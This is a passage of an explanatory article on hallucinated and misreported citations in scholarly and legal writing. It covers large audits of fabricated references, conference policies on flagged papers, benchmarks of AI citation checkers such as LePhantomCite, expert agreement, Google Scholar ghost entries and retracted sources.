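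In the notation above, the share of unmatched references was about *F* before language models and *bD* + (1 − *b*)*F* afterwards. Subtracting the first from the second cancels most of the false alarms and leaves *b*(*D* − *F*), which is close to *b* if the search flags nearly all non-existent works and few real ones.

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a social science archive. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025 across the four collections, assuming the trends up to August continued to the end of the year.

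The subtraction works only if *F* has stayed the same. If authors now cite more blog posts, model documentation and very recent preprints than they did in 2021, some of the excess references are real works. Zhao and colleagues removed many non-academic sources and found more unmatched references in papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI writing, which supports their interpretation. They expect their estimate to be too low because they looked only for titles that do not exist, so a real title with invented authors counts as a match.

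A second large audit, which Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet*, started from identifiers instead. According to Badalova and Mayr's summary, the researchers took 97.1 million references that had a DOI or a PubMed number (the identifier used in the main index of medical research) from articles in PubMed Central. They treated a reference as suspicious if its identifier led to a different work and its title was also missing from the major databases. After further filtering, including a language model and validation by people, they reported 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

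An identifier that belongs to another paper is stronger evidence against a particular reference than a missing database entry, because it contradicts the reference. It does not show how the error arose. Checking identifiers also excludes the roughly 28 million references without one, and invented references may well lack identifiers more often than real ones do.

The totals depend heavily on the method. According to Tay, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. The papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled from PubMed Central have about 51 references each, so their 0.27% comes to roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, about 27 times as many. The figure from *The Lancet* is best read as a minimum, since it counts only cases that passed every filter. Zhao and colleagues' estimate includes far more kinds of reference but depends on a stable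 false alarm rate. Both audits, and Veerbeek's, show a steep rise since 2023.

Veerbeek's team also used a language model with a search engine, but only to clear references. The team dropped the case if the model found the work; otherwise, a person had to investigate before anyone called the reference fabricated. The team finally counted 748 fabricated references in the 208 articles, which made up about one in 550 articles since 2023 and one in 200 in the most recent period.

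### What conferences do with a flag

ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting and ran an automated check on their references. ICLR says the system "had a significant false positive rate", so area chairs, who oversee the review of a group of papers, looked at the flags first. The program chairs then checked every flagged reference. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper. The conference rejected all papers with confirmed hallucinated references without completing their review, but let authors appeal.

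The ACL rejected its 100 or more papers much later in the process, after accepting them. It had reason to check references because *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) had found more than 100 papers with hallucinated references among those accepted for EMNLP 2025, another of the field's large conferences. The ACL ran its automated check on the final versions of papers for its own meeting, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed the flagged cases. By then some authors might already have made travel plans. The rejections stood, and an update to the ACL's statement says that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

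People can confirm a flag only if they agree on what they are looking for. The ACL's statement refers to non-existent literature but gives no detailed definition. ICML (2026) gave its area chairs a list:

| What is wrong with the reference | Does it count as hallucinated? |
|---|---|
| No document has a title anywhere near the one given | Yes |
| The title differs slightly | No |
| A few authors are missing or misspelled | No |
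| The author list belongs to another publication | No, because this is a common BibTeX error |
| The list includes people who did not write the work | Yes |
| The venue is real but wrong for this work | No |
| There is no evidence that the venue exists | Yes |

The list also allows general references to real things that have no proper publication, such as "GPT-4o, OpenAI et al. 2024". Other cases are harder to judge. The QSYM reference, which lists five wrong authors, would be acceptable if the names came from another entry in the writer's files, but hallucinated if a model had made them up. An area chair would have to find out where the names came from. ICML tells area chairs to take unclear cases to a more senior colleague.

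Kim and colleagues contrast this list with ICLR's looser description, which covers documents that do not exist and "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". The two standards are probably closer than that suggests, since ICML says its list follows ICLR's guidance. The consequences differ more. ICLR rejected a paper for one confirmed case. At ICML, an area chair who found one hallucinated reference and no other sign of careless AI use only had to tell the authors. If there were two such references, or one along with other evidence, the area chair had to report it to the program chairs, and the review continued in the meantime.

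ICML's threshold protects authors from a single mistaken judgement, but many papers will fall below it. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the growth in unmatched references came from papers where they made up less than a tenth of the reference list.

The definition also affects which software ranks best. Four of the 14 error types in Kim and colleagues' collection concern real works with wrong details, such as a paper attributed to the wrong conference. When they counted flags on those four types as false alarms, bibtex-updater on its own moved ahead of the two-stage checker, because it had flagged only 60% of such references and the two-stage checker had flagged 99%. A conference looking for fabricated works should therefore use a different ranking from a copy editor looking for any mistake.

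A failed database search would not meet arXiv's standard of "incontrovertible evidence" for its one-year ban. Tay reports that after the ban, arXiv will take an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them, and that Thomas Dietterich announced the penalty in a thread on X, not on a formal policy page. The high standard protects honest authors but limits how often the archive can act, an objection that appears in the Times Higher Education headline *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. Before the ban, Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of the non-existent citations in submissions passed arXiv's moderation.

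### When the author cannot fix the problem

Java's compiler also rejects some harmless programs, such as one with a call to `scores.length()` in a branch that never runs. But the programmer can delete the branch or write `scores.size()` and compile again, usually within a minute. They can also act on the error without knowing how common such errors are, because the program has broken a published rule.

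Suppose a historian cites a book printed by a small regional press in 1974, and the software flags the reference because no database lists the book. The reference is already correct, and rewording it won't make the book appear in Crossref. The historian can send the editor a photograph of the title page or a library's catalogue entry, but this helps only if a person reads the appeal. Otherwise, the historian can clear the flag only by removing the citation or replacing it with a work that the databases contain. If conferences and journals acted on flags without review, authors would have a reason to avoid older books, small publishers and work in other languages.

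A wrong flag also does more harm than a wrong compiler error. Kim and colleagues describe it as an accusation against a named author, and at realistic base rates most such accusations would be false. The historian may convince one editor that the reference is correct, but the next person who cites the book will get the same flag.

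## Checking whether the source supports the claim

Some AI tools now invent very few references. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave 150 medical prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool that retrieves publications before it answers. They examined all 4,979 citations in the answers and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the cited papers support the medical claims in the answers, which cannot be determined from a bibliographic database.

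### From a sentence to a verdict

A support check starts with a sentence and the work it cites, and it has four steps:

1. Split the sentence into single claims.
2. Obtain the full text of the cited work.
3. Find the passages that bear on each claim.
4. Decide whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or do not address it.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, built a program along these lines to test AI answers to legal, medical and research questions. A language model extracts the claims and their references from an answer. For each claim, the program runs up to five rounds of web searches, usually downloading at most two web pages and one PDF per round. It cuts the downloaded text into blocks and keeps those closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. A language model reads these and judges separately whether the reference is right and whether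 the source backs the content. If either answer is no, the claim counts as hallucinated. The program records technical failures separately, for the same reason a citation checker needs the label "not checked".

A program can retrieve a source's text if it is freely available, and can search that text for the exact words a sentence puts in quotation marks. The result of the search is almost as definite as a compiler's lookup of a method name. The search needs a few rules, because writers put altered letters in square brackets and replace omitted words with dots, and PDFs split words at the ends of lines. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, a study of citations in legal briefs, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found differences as small as "fact checking" for "factchecking". They decided not to penalize a checker for either flagging or ignoring such a difference.

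Everything else takes judgement. To split a sentence, a program has to identify which parts are separate claims. It can look for the right passage by ranking blocks of text by similarity, but the remark that limits a finding may use quite different words and appear ten pages later. Older programs use even less of the text. SAFE, a widely used checker, uses only the snippets that a search engine displays. Fan and colleagues point out that it can reject a true claim because the snippet omits the relevant passage, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

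### A correct reference for the wrong conclusion

Suppose a study followed 2,000 women over 65 and found that those who chose to take a certain supplement had fewer falls. A review article cites it to support the sentence "The supplement prevents falls in adults." The DOI in the reference leads to the study, and the title, authors, journal and year all match. İlter's program would return "verified", and the reference would pass all six of the small tests in *HALLMARK*.

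The sentence claims that the supplement prevents falls and that it does so for people in general, but the study supports neither claim. Women who choose to take a supplement may have been healthier to begin with, which could explain the difference in falls. The study also included no men and nobody under 65. However, it doesn't contradict the sentence, since the supplement may well prevent falls in everyone. A checker that looked only for contradictions would accept the sentence, so checkers need a separate "does not address" verdict.

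Suppose the review article had contained the sentence "The supplement may reduce falls in older adults." Some careful readers would accept this, because "may" leaves the cause open and women over 65 are older adults. Others would object that many older adults are men, and that "reduce" still describes a cause when the study found only an association. If the study's own abstract contained the same sentence, readers who checked the claim against the researchers' conclusion would accept it, while those who checked it against the data would not. Both groups would have read the study correctly but would disagree about what a citation is supposed to guarantee.

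Real cases can involve equally fine distinctions. One brief in the collection of Liu and colleagues cites a court as holding that an accommodation for disabled people must be for their benefit and "not merely the personal gain of the requester". The court wrote "a developer" where the brief has "the requester". An AI agent that checked the brief accepted the wording as a paraphrase but noted that it would fail as a direct quotation. That seems reasonable, but a developer is only one kind of requester, so a strict reader could say the brief widened the rule.

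*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether the source is adequate for the reader's purpose. Even a sentence that described the supplement study exactly would be a poor basis for advising a man of 40.

### LePhantomCite

Liu and colleagues tested how well language models find different kinds of citation error, using LePhantomCite, their collection of 1,300 short legal texts. Of these, 1,000 are excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are statements by language models of what a court decided. The researchers checked these by hand and found only 42 correct. They used 390 of the 1,300 texts for the test.

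An American case citation has several parts that can be wrong. In "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)", the names are the parties, and "997 F.2d 762" gives the volume, series and first page of the printed decision. 767 is the page with the passage the lawyer relies on, and the parentheses give the court and the year.

The main test used GPT-5 as an agent. For each text, it could take up to 30 steps to look up citations in CourtListener, a free library of American court decisions, open a decision and search its text, or search the web. It kept a running list of what it had confirmed, rejected or left open. Liu and colleagues gave one set of results in a blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, and the current paper has another. They also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, in Anthropic's agent Claude Code. The table shows the share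 of errors that each found.

| Error | Form it took in the test | GPT-5, blog post | GPT-5, current paper | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A made-up series with random numbers | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | The name or number of another real case | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Misquotation | One or two words replaced with near-synonyms | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | The court's conclusion reworded to make it false, or misstated by a language model | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
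| Wrong page reference | An earlier page of the same decision | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |

A database lookup can expose a non-existent case or a wrong name, and GPT-5 found nearly all of these errors. However, the non-existent cases were easier to detect than many that chatbots invent. "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" refers to a series that does not exist, while chatbots often invent citations with a real series and a believable number.

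Finding the other errors requires the text of the decision. Opus 4.8 missed more than a quarter of the misquotations, which should be the easiest of these errors to find because they take only a string search. An agent has to decide to run that search for every quotation and then rely on the result. GPT-5 sometimes found a passage, searched again in slightly different words, found nothing and became less confident in what it had already confirmed. It ran out of steps on 36.7% of the texts, which accounted for a quarter of the errors it missed. An ordinary program that searched for every quotation would have avoided that problem, provided it had the decisions.

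GPT-5 missed about one in six misrepresentations. Some of the planted ones are obvious, such as a change from one legal basis to an unrelated one, so the agent might miss a larger share of the subtle distortions a lawyer would produce.

The agent also raised many false alarms. The paper gives two sets of totals for GPT-5. In one, GPT-5 found 82.8% of all errors, and its precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 47.6%. In the other, which fits the current paper's figures in the table, it found 84.4% of errors and its precision works out at about 41%. Opus 4.8 found only 62.8% of the errors, but its precision was 76.1%. By a rough calculation, GPT-5 raised about three false alarms for every four texts and Opus 4.8 about one for every six. Both would have lower precision on ordinary briefs, where errors are presumably rarer than in this collection, in which nearly a quarter of the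 citations contain one.

Some unexpected flags were correct. GPT-5 found more than ten slips that the lawyers themselves had made, including "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659", and the researchers corrected their labels to include them.

### Page numbers and other things a checker cannot open

The page numbers in a case citation come from the printed volumes of commercial publishers. The decisions are in the public domain, but free copies often lack the official page numbers, which for many cases are available only through the paid services Westlaw and LexisNexis. A checker with a free copy can find the right passage but can't tell whether it is on page 767 or 764. In their blog post, Liu and colleagues therefore attribute the 18.2% figure to lack of access, not to any weakness of the model.

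That explanation is probably right for most of the failures, but if page references could not be checked against public sources, according to the paper, GPT-5 should not have caught 52.8% of the wrong ones. It may have flagged more page numbers because it couldn't confirm them. The lower precision in the same results would fit this, but nobody can test it from the published figures, because the models' output did not identify which kind of error was being flagged. Opus 4.8 caught almost no wrong page references, perhaps because it seldom flagged what it could not check. A high detection rate for this kind of error may therefore reflect a tendency to flag unconfirmed references more than evidence that they are wrong.

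A checker may also be unable to find a decision at all. About one in ten of the case citations in the original briefs was missing from CourtListener. The researchers left those citations unaltered, so every flag on one was a false alarm. The small open model Qwen3.5-27B flagged 65.9% of those in the test, GPT-5 24.0% and Opus 4.8 10.9%. In one instance, GPT-5 searched the web for a missing decision and found a PDF in a law school's online archive. The search result showed the right Westlaw number and the name of a party, which was enough to confirm that the decision existed. But GPT-5 had seen only a snippet, so it left the claim about the decision's content unresolved.

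Software is not always allowed to use sources that people can read for free. CanLII, Canada's free case-law library, has most of the country's court decisions, but Liu and colleagues report that it does not allow automated agents.

Many scientific articles are behind paywalls, and the free version may not be the one the author cited. *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, an assessment of an AI-written review of research on cross-education (a training effect), found that 52 of the review's 62 citations were to open-access sources. Two of these were preprints that differed meaningfully from the articles later published. A checker that compares a claim with the preprint when the author read the published article, or the other way round, can reach the wrong verdict even if it reads the text correctly.

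### How often people misreport their sources

Researchers were misreporting sources long before they had language models. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 statements in medical publications with the works they cited. This literature uses "quotation" for any statement attributed to a source, with or without quotation marks. On average, 16.9% of the statements misreported their source in some way, and 8.0% did so seriously.

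One of their examples of a serious error is a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, that cited sources which did not mention the syndrome. A minor one is a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A program that searched the source for the number 42 would have found it and accepted the claim.

Error rates vary so much between studies that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. The average also depends on how researchers count. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), by the same two researchers, had estimated a rate of 25.4% from 28 studies. Many studies report only how many references they checked, but authors cite each reference about 1.56 times on average, so dividing the errors by the number of references makes the rate too high. When Baethge and Jergas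 corrected for this in the older 28 studies, the estimate dropped to 17.0%. The correction, rather than more careful authors, therefore explains nearly all of the fall to 16.9%. They also found no improvement over time in statements published between 1984 and 2022.

Serious misreporting is far more common than invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central in August 2025 were hallucinated, about a thirtieth of the 8.0% rate for serious misreporting. The two figures count slightly different things, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

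Unsupported claims are more common than citations to non-existent works, so a support checker's flags are more likely to be right than an existence checker's. If a checker catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct items, 44% of its flags are right at a base rate of 8.0%, and 65% are right at 16.9%. At the 0.39% estimated for non-existent works on arXiv, only 3.4% are right. A support checker can therefore be useful with a false alarm rate that would make an existence checker nearly worthless, as long as people can agree which flags are right.

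### Whether AI answers match their own sources

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, a program that tests the sources language models give for medical answers. The evaluation covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of a statement and a source. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers contained at least one statement that the sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

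If unsupported statements were spread at random, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). More than half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported, so the unsupported statements must cluster in some answers. The test was also lenient. An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), counts a statement as supported if any source in the same answer supports it. A reader who checked only the link next to a statement could find it unsupported more often.

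These models are old by now. Fan and colleagues used newer ones and separated wrong references from unsupported content. Their collection has 950 opening questions, each followed by two further questions in the same conversation, and the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. On research questions, these shares of claims failed:

| Model | Wrong reference, no search | Wrong reference, with search | Unsupported content, no search | Unsupported content, with search |
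|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking mode) | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Web search removed about four fifths of the wrong references for both models, but only 30% of the unsupported content for GPT-5.2 and 65% for Opus 4.5. In one example, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA, a set of test questions, but said the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, their answers must not change over time.

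Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the models being unable to open PDFs from the links they found, since many research papers are mainly available in that format. GPT-5.2 retrieved research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopaedic sources. Some of Opus's lead may therefore come from choosing sources it could read rather than from reading them more carefully.

### How far expert readers agree

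Every figure for a support checker depends on somebody's verdicts, and careful readers do not always reach the same ones. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. If *p* is the share of items on which two raters agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Seven of the studies that Baethge and Jergas combined reported kappa, a measure of how much two raters agree beyond chance, and the average was 0.73. Suppose two raters each mark 17 of 100 statements as wrong. By chance alone they would agree on about 72 of the 100 (0.17² + 0.83²). With a kappa of 0.73, they agree on about 92. Each rater then marks about four statements as wrong that the other does not, so they both mark only about 13 of the same statements.

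A program as good as the second rater would therefore find only about 78% of the errors the first rater marked, and only about 78% of its flags would match the first rater's. A much higher score would mean the program had learned one person's habits, or that the labellers had discussed their differences first. Baethge and Jergas say that no gold standard exists and that personal judgement always plays a part, though they consider most cases straightforward. They note that raters may agree more on serious errors than on minor ones.

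Fan and colleagues found almost the same level of agreement. Two postgraduate students judged more than 120 claims from ten answers, which took around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. They agreed on the content of 92.5% of the claims. The program agreed with the students' joint verdict on 87.9%, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. If the remaining 12% were all false alarms by the program, the true rate of unsupported content for Opus 4.5 with search would be about 17%, not the 29.5% reported above. If they were all misses, it would be about 42%. The true rate is probably well inside that range, since the program is likely to err in both directions.

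In the 2024 version of their study, Wu and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, an article about the work, adds that the doctors agreed with each other less often than that. The trade site Everything PR reports that the figures in the published version were 88.7% for the program and 86.1% for the doctors, based on three doctors and 400 pairs.

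The program's score measures its agreement with the doctors' consensus, which evens out individual errors, while the doctors' score measures agreement between individuals, who can each be wrong. The scores therefore don't show that the program judged better than a doctor. If three equally accurate doctors err independently and any two agree 86.1% of the time, each must be right about 92.5% of the time, and their majority about 98%. An equally accurate fourth doctor would match that majority on about 91% of the pairs, slightly more than the program did.

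The labels for misrepresented content in LePhantomCite seem more reliable. A second expert reviewed 40 of them and agreed with 95%, and the other two were borderline. Most of these errors are false statements by language models about what a court decided. The researchers created the rest by deliberately changing correct statements, so they knew what was wrong with each. Someone checking a sentence like the one about falls in older adults doesn't know in advance what, if anything, is wrong with it.

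### What stronger models would change

Much of this will improve as models do. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 repeated an identical search of the same decision in 39% of the texts, and that 21.4% of its misses came from lapses such as stopping early or returning its answer in the wrong format. Only 7.4% of Opus 4.8's calls repeated earlier ones, and it was much less likely to treat a gap in CourtListener as proof of invention. A model that can read a whole article also doesn't need to select 1,500 words that might leave out the limitations. Models released since these tests will probably read more reliably still, and may well notice immediately that a study of older women is not evidence about men.

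However, an agent that reads better still cannot open a paywalled article or find page numbers in a text that lacks them. A stronger agent can look harder for a free copy, as GPT-5 did, but a subscription would help a weaker agent more. Some searches in commercial legal databases cost up to $100 each. The need for access may grow, because newer models cite less famous cases, which free libraries are more likely to lack. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had over 500 later citations, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o.

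A model also cannot settle a disagreement about the standard. Many studies of medical citations count it as an error when an author cites a review article for a finding that the review took from another paper. Baethge and Jergas put the rate of these secondary quotations at 5.3%. The review contains the finding, so a support checker would pass the citation, as would a perfect reader who hadn't been told the rule. A journal could write down such a rule and decide whether "may reduce" is acceptable for an association. Until it does, a more capable model will have better reasons for its verdict on the falls sentence, but no more authority than a careful reader who disagrees.

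The errors that are hardest to score are also likely to become a larger share of those that remain. In *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught*, Garner, who writes about legal style, notes that fabrications are easy to expose and that courts now punish them. He therefore thinks the mistakes most likely to survive will be older kinds, such as a real case stretched past what it decided or a quotation trimmed until its meaning changes. At least one judge already checks for these. Guido Calabresi, of the federal appeals court in New York, told Garner that his clerks begin with the citations in every brief and grade each on whether the lawyers quoted it accurately and whether it supports their claim.

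### Whether a program does what was wanted

A program can still be wrong when every name in it resolves and every type fits. For example, a function called `mean` that divides by `n + 1` may use only real methods, but it calculates the mean incorrectly. Similarly, a review article can cite a real study that doesn't support its claim. To find either mistake, somebody has to compare the code with a specification, or the claim with the text of its source.

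In one respect the citation is easier to check, because its source already exists. A programmer may have no written record of what `mean` should return for an empty list, but the supplement study describes its participants. The programmer has the larger advantage, though, of being able to run the function. A test that expects 4.5 for the scores 4 and 5 gives the same result whoever runs it, and colleagues who disagree about the empty list can settle the question once by adding a test. An editor can write a rule about associations and causes, but somebody still has to interpret it for each new sentence.

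Checks on code often leave this question out too. For programming tasks, Fan and colleagues had a language model look for packages, imports and function calls that do not exist, but did not test whether the code did what the user had asked. An answer whose code ran without errors but computed the wrong average would have counted as free of hallucinations. The hallucination rates for Opus 4.5 with web search, 29.0% on programming and 29.6% on research questions, are therefore not directly comparable. The programming figure is the share of whole answers with at least one invented package, function or option, while the research figure is the share of single claims with a wrong reference or unsupported content.

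## When the records or the source are wrong

An existence check relies on a database, and a support check relies on the cited text. If either is wrong, a checker can work correctly and still accept a bad citation. Databases sometimes list works that nobody wrote. A journal may have retracted a cited paper, or a court may have overruled a cited decision, and even a work in good standing can be mistaken.

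### How a nonexistent work gets an entry

Some results in Google Scholar carry the label "[CITATION]" and usually have no link. According to Google Scholar's *Search Help*, these are articles that other articles refer to but that Google hasn't found online. Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google's software extracts the reference lists from the papers it collects and tries to match each reference to a document in its index. If it finds no match, it can create an entry from the reference alone, using the title, authors and year that the citing paper gave. The entry has no abstract because Google never had the work. Tay suspects that several papers have to cite a work before it gets an entry.

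These entries are useful for real works that exist only in print, such as the historian's 1974 book or some old or foreign court decisions. But a reference list doesn't show whether a work exists, so an invented article can get the same kind of entry and accumulate citations. A citation index can add an invented article automatically, whereas an invented package name stays invalid until somebody registers it.

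### The "Van der Geer" article

The best-documented case is older than chatbots. The publisher Elsevier made up a reference to show authors how to format one. It cited "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*. Neither the article nor the journal existed. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) found 398 papers in Web of Science, a commercial citation index, that cited the made-up article.

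Nearly 90% of these were conference papers, and almost two thirds of those appeared in Procedia, an Elsevier series. Conference organisers had given authors a template that ended with the example reference. Harzing concluded that some authors had added their own references and forgotten to delete the example. Procedia had published nearly 85,000 papers, so fewer than 0.5% of them contained the mistake.

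A leftover line in a reference list doesn't explain why authors also cited the article in their text. Harzing opened 12 of the 20 most-cited papers in the group, and eight of them cited it to support a statement on an unrelated subject. She suspects that numbered references hid the error and that faulty typesetting software may have contributed. The example was first in the list in six of the 12 papers, so a "[1]" meant for another work could have ended up pointing to it. Retraction Watch contacted several authors for *The “phantom reference”*. All blamed a mistake, and one thought that somebody had confused two similar references.

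Harzing (2019) reported in *The phantom reference strikes again* that the count had passed 500 by November 2019. A checker that treated citations by other papers as evidence would have found hundreds of apparent confirmations. Kroonenberg became suspicious because a journal in this field was unlikely to have reached volume 163, and the only journal he could find with a similar name had started in 2002, two years after the article was supposedly published.

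Such an entry sometimes refers to a real work. A reader of the Retraction Watch article described an unpublished conference poster from 1999 that an influential thesis in music research had cited as a paper. Hundreds of later authors repeated the reference, misspelled the researchers' names and gave one of the main results as anything from 50 to 450 milliseconds. In 2008 a journal invited the original researchers to publish a proper article.

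### A ghost paper with 43 citations

In December 2025, a journal edited by the education researcher Ben Williamson received a submission that cited an article Williamson had never written, "Education governance and datafication". As Williamson (2026) recounts in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, a web search then found the same title with a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva, and a different journal and year. Google Scholar had a [CITATION] entry for it with 43 citations.

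Some of the citing papers appeared to date from 2019 and 2021. Tay took this as a sign that people had made the error before ChatGPT existed, but warned that the dates might be wrong. The dates were probably wrong. A reader who traced 41 of the citing works replied that one was dated December 31, 2023, and the rest were from 2024 or later. The journal's own data indicated that it had received the article dated 2021 in 2025.

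The reader also found at least 30 different versions of the reference. Nine were to nonexistent books from the publisher Routledge and four to encyclopedia entries with made-up DOIs. Only three references to a journal article were identical, so most of the authors can't have copied the reference from one another. More likely, their chatbots generated similar references independently, as models do with package names, and Google Scholar grouped the variants together. A later study of this case, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, describes such references as predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. The entry's count of 43 mostly reflects the tendency of language models to produce similar references, rather than how many authors found an article useful.

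### When a citation becomes proof

Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper. It answered that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that only cited it. A paid version sometimes found a social media post that exposed the paper as fake, but the answer changed with the wording of the question. These models were from late 2025, and newer ones may be better at distinguishing a work from a mention of it.

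Google Scholar blocks most automated searches, so chatbots seldom retrieve its entries directly. Copies of the entries reach them through other sources, such as reference managers and library systems. Tay describes library software that turns an unmatched reference into what looks like a catalogue record, with a button for requesting the work.

The same thing happens with court cases. For *Doppelgänger Hallucinations Test for Google Against the 22 Fake Citations*, Ratashak searched Google for 22 invented cases from a 2024 Missouri lawsuit. Google showed an AI-written summary for just under half of them, and five of those summaries treated the fake case as real. The test was small and run by one consultant, but the cases were already known to be fake.

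People make the same inference. Rolling Stone reported that when Andrew Heiss of Georgia State University looked up his students' fake sources in Google Scholar, he found dozens of published articles citing slight variations of them. His students couldn't understand why they lost marks for sources that real articles cited. Many researchers don't read what they cite either. Tay mentions a 2003 estimate that only about 20% of authors read the original papers in their reference lists.

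Tay calls the result "citogenesis", a word from the web comic xkcd for an error that acquires a source because somebody repeats it. An invented reference appears in a real paper, a second author or a chatbot finds that paper and accepts the reference, and the next search finds two papers that cite it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* measured how often references match no real publication but are already listed in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. The rate has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections the study examined. Real works missing from the internet also get such entries, but they are unlikely to explain a sudden rise.

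This growth also affects the audits. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title. This avoids rejecting obscure real works, but it also means accepting any invented title that enough papers cite, which is one more reason to treat their estimate of non-existent citations as low. The audit by Veerbeek's team had a similar weakness. It used a small language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to clear references by web search, and the model could have mistaken a page citing a work for the work itself.

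Zhao and colleagues also expect future models to learn invented references from the papers they train on. Tay doubts that the older, human errors had this effect, because each one is such a tiny part of the training data. Tay knows of no study that has tested this.

### Better evidence that a work exists

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are less exposed because, as far as Tay can tell, they display only references that match a work in their index. They don't create entries for unmatched references. Tools that search these databases can still return bad papers, but they shouldn't return a work that exists only in reference lists.

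A checker can also match references too loosely. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how Guillaume Cabanac learned of the false *Nature* paper under his name. Google Scholar had linked the false reference to his real preprint, so it notified him that a dental journal had cited his work. The preprint was probably the origin of the reference, and the journal later corrected the reference to cite it. But a checker that accepted the link would have passed a reference with the wrong title, journal and DOI. A worse match would add a citation to an unrelated paper, and anyone who followed the link would still find a real work.

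For journal articles, the journal's own archive is better evidence than an index or a web search. A journal's table of contents lists every article in the journal, just as a software library's list of methods covers every method. One version of the ghost paper is supposedly on pages 3515 to 3531 of volume 27 of *Education and Information Technologies*. If the volume contains no such article, the reference is wrong, even if many papers repeat it.

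*Nature*'s reporters used this test when they checked 100 suspicious publications by hand. They tried the link or DOI, then searched the web, and then went to the archive of the cited journal. They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of the publications, found that the suspicious references in 22 were genuine, and could not decide about the other 13. These included articles in non-English regional journals, whose archives are harder to search. Books and reports are not listed in a journal's table of contents, so the checker has to search for them instead.

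### Retracted papers

A journal retracts an article to tell readers not to rely on it any more. The article usually stays online with a notice attached. Its title and authors stay the same, and its DOI still works, so a reference to it passes an existence check. The reference also passes a support check if the citing text describes the article accurately. To find the problem, someone has to do a *status check*, which means looking up whether the work is still considered valid.

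For papers, checking for retraction can be a simple lookup in a database, as in Samsonau's program. Naddaf and Quill mention similar tools, including bibCheck, which Cabanac developed with the French research agency CNRS, and one at the publisher Frontiers. Frontiers says that about 5% of manuscripts show possible problems with references. That figure combines retracted, irrelevant and hallucinated works and includes some false flags, so it isn't a rate for retracted work alone. According to Williamson, "zombie citation" originally meant a reference to a retracted publication, and only later an invented one.

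The longest delay usually comes before the retraction. In 1998 *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper suggesting a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Ten co-authors withdrew that interpretation in 2004, but the journal did not retract the paper until 2010. Until then, a search for a full retraction would have found nothing, although large studies had contradicted the paper well before.

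A retraction may also reach other copies and records of a paper late or never. Google Scholar adds new papers several times a week, but its help page says that updates to existing records take six to nine months, or even a year or longer, because its software has to revisit the original website. Plagiarism Today's *The Challenge of Zombie Plagiarism* points out that shadow libraries, which distribute papers without permission, don't mark works as retracted, and that some predatory journals, which publish almost anything for a fee, never retract at all. A PDF saved before the retraction has no notice on it either.

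Citing a retracted paper is not always a mistake. A history of the vaccine scare, for example, has to cite Wakefield's paper. A program can find the retraction, but somebody has to read the sentence to see whether the author relies on the paper or discusses what was wrong with it.

### Overruled cases

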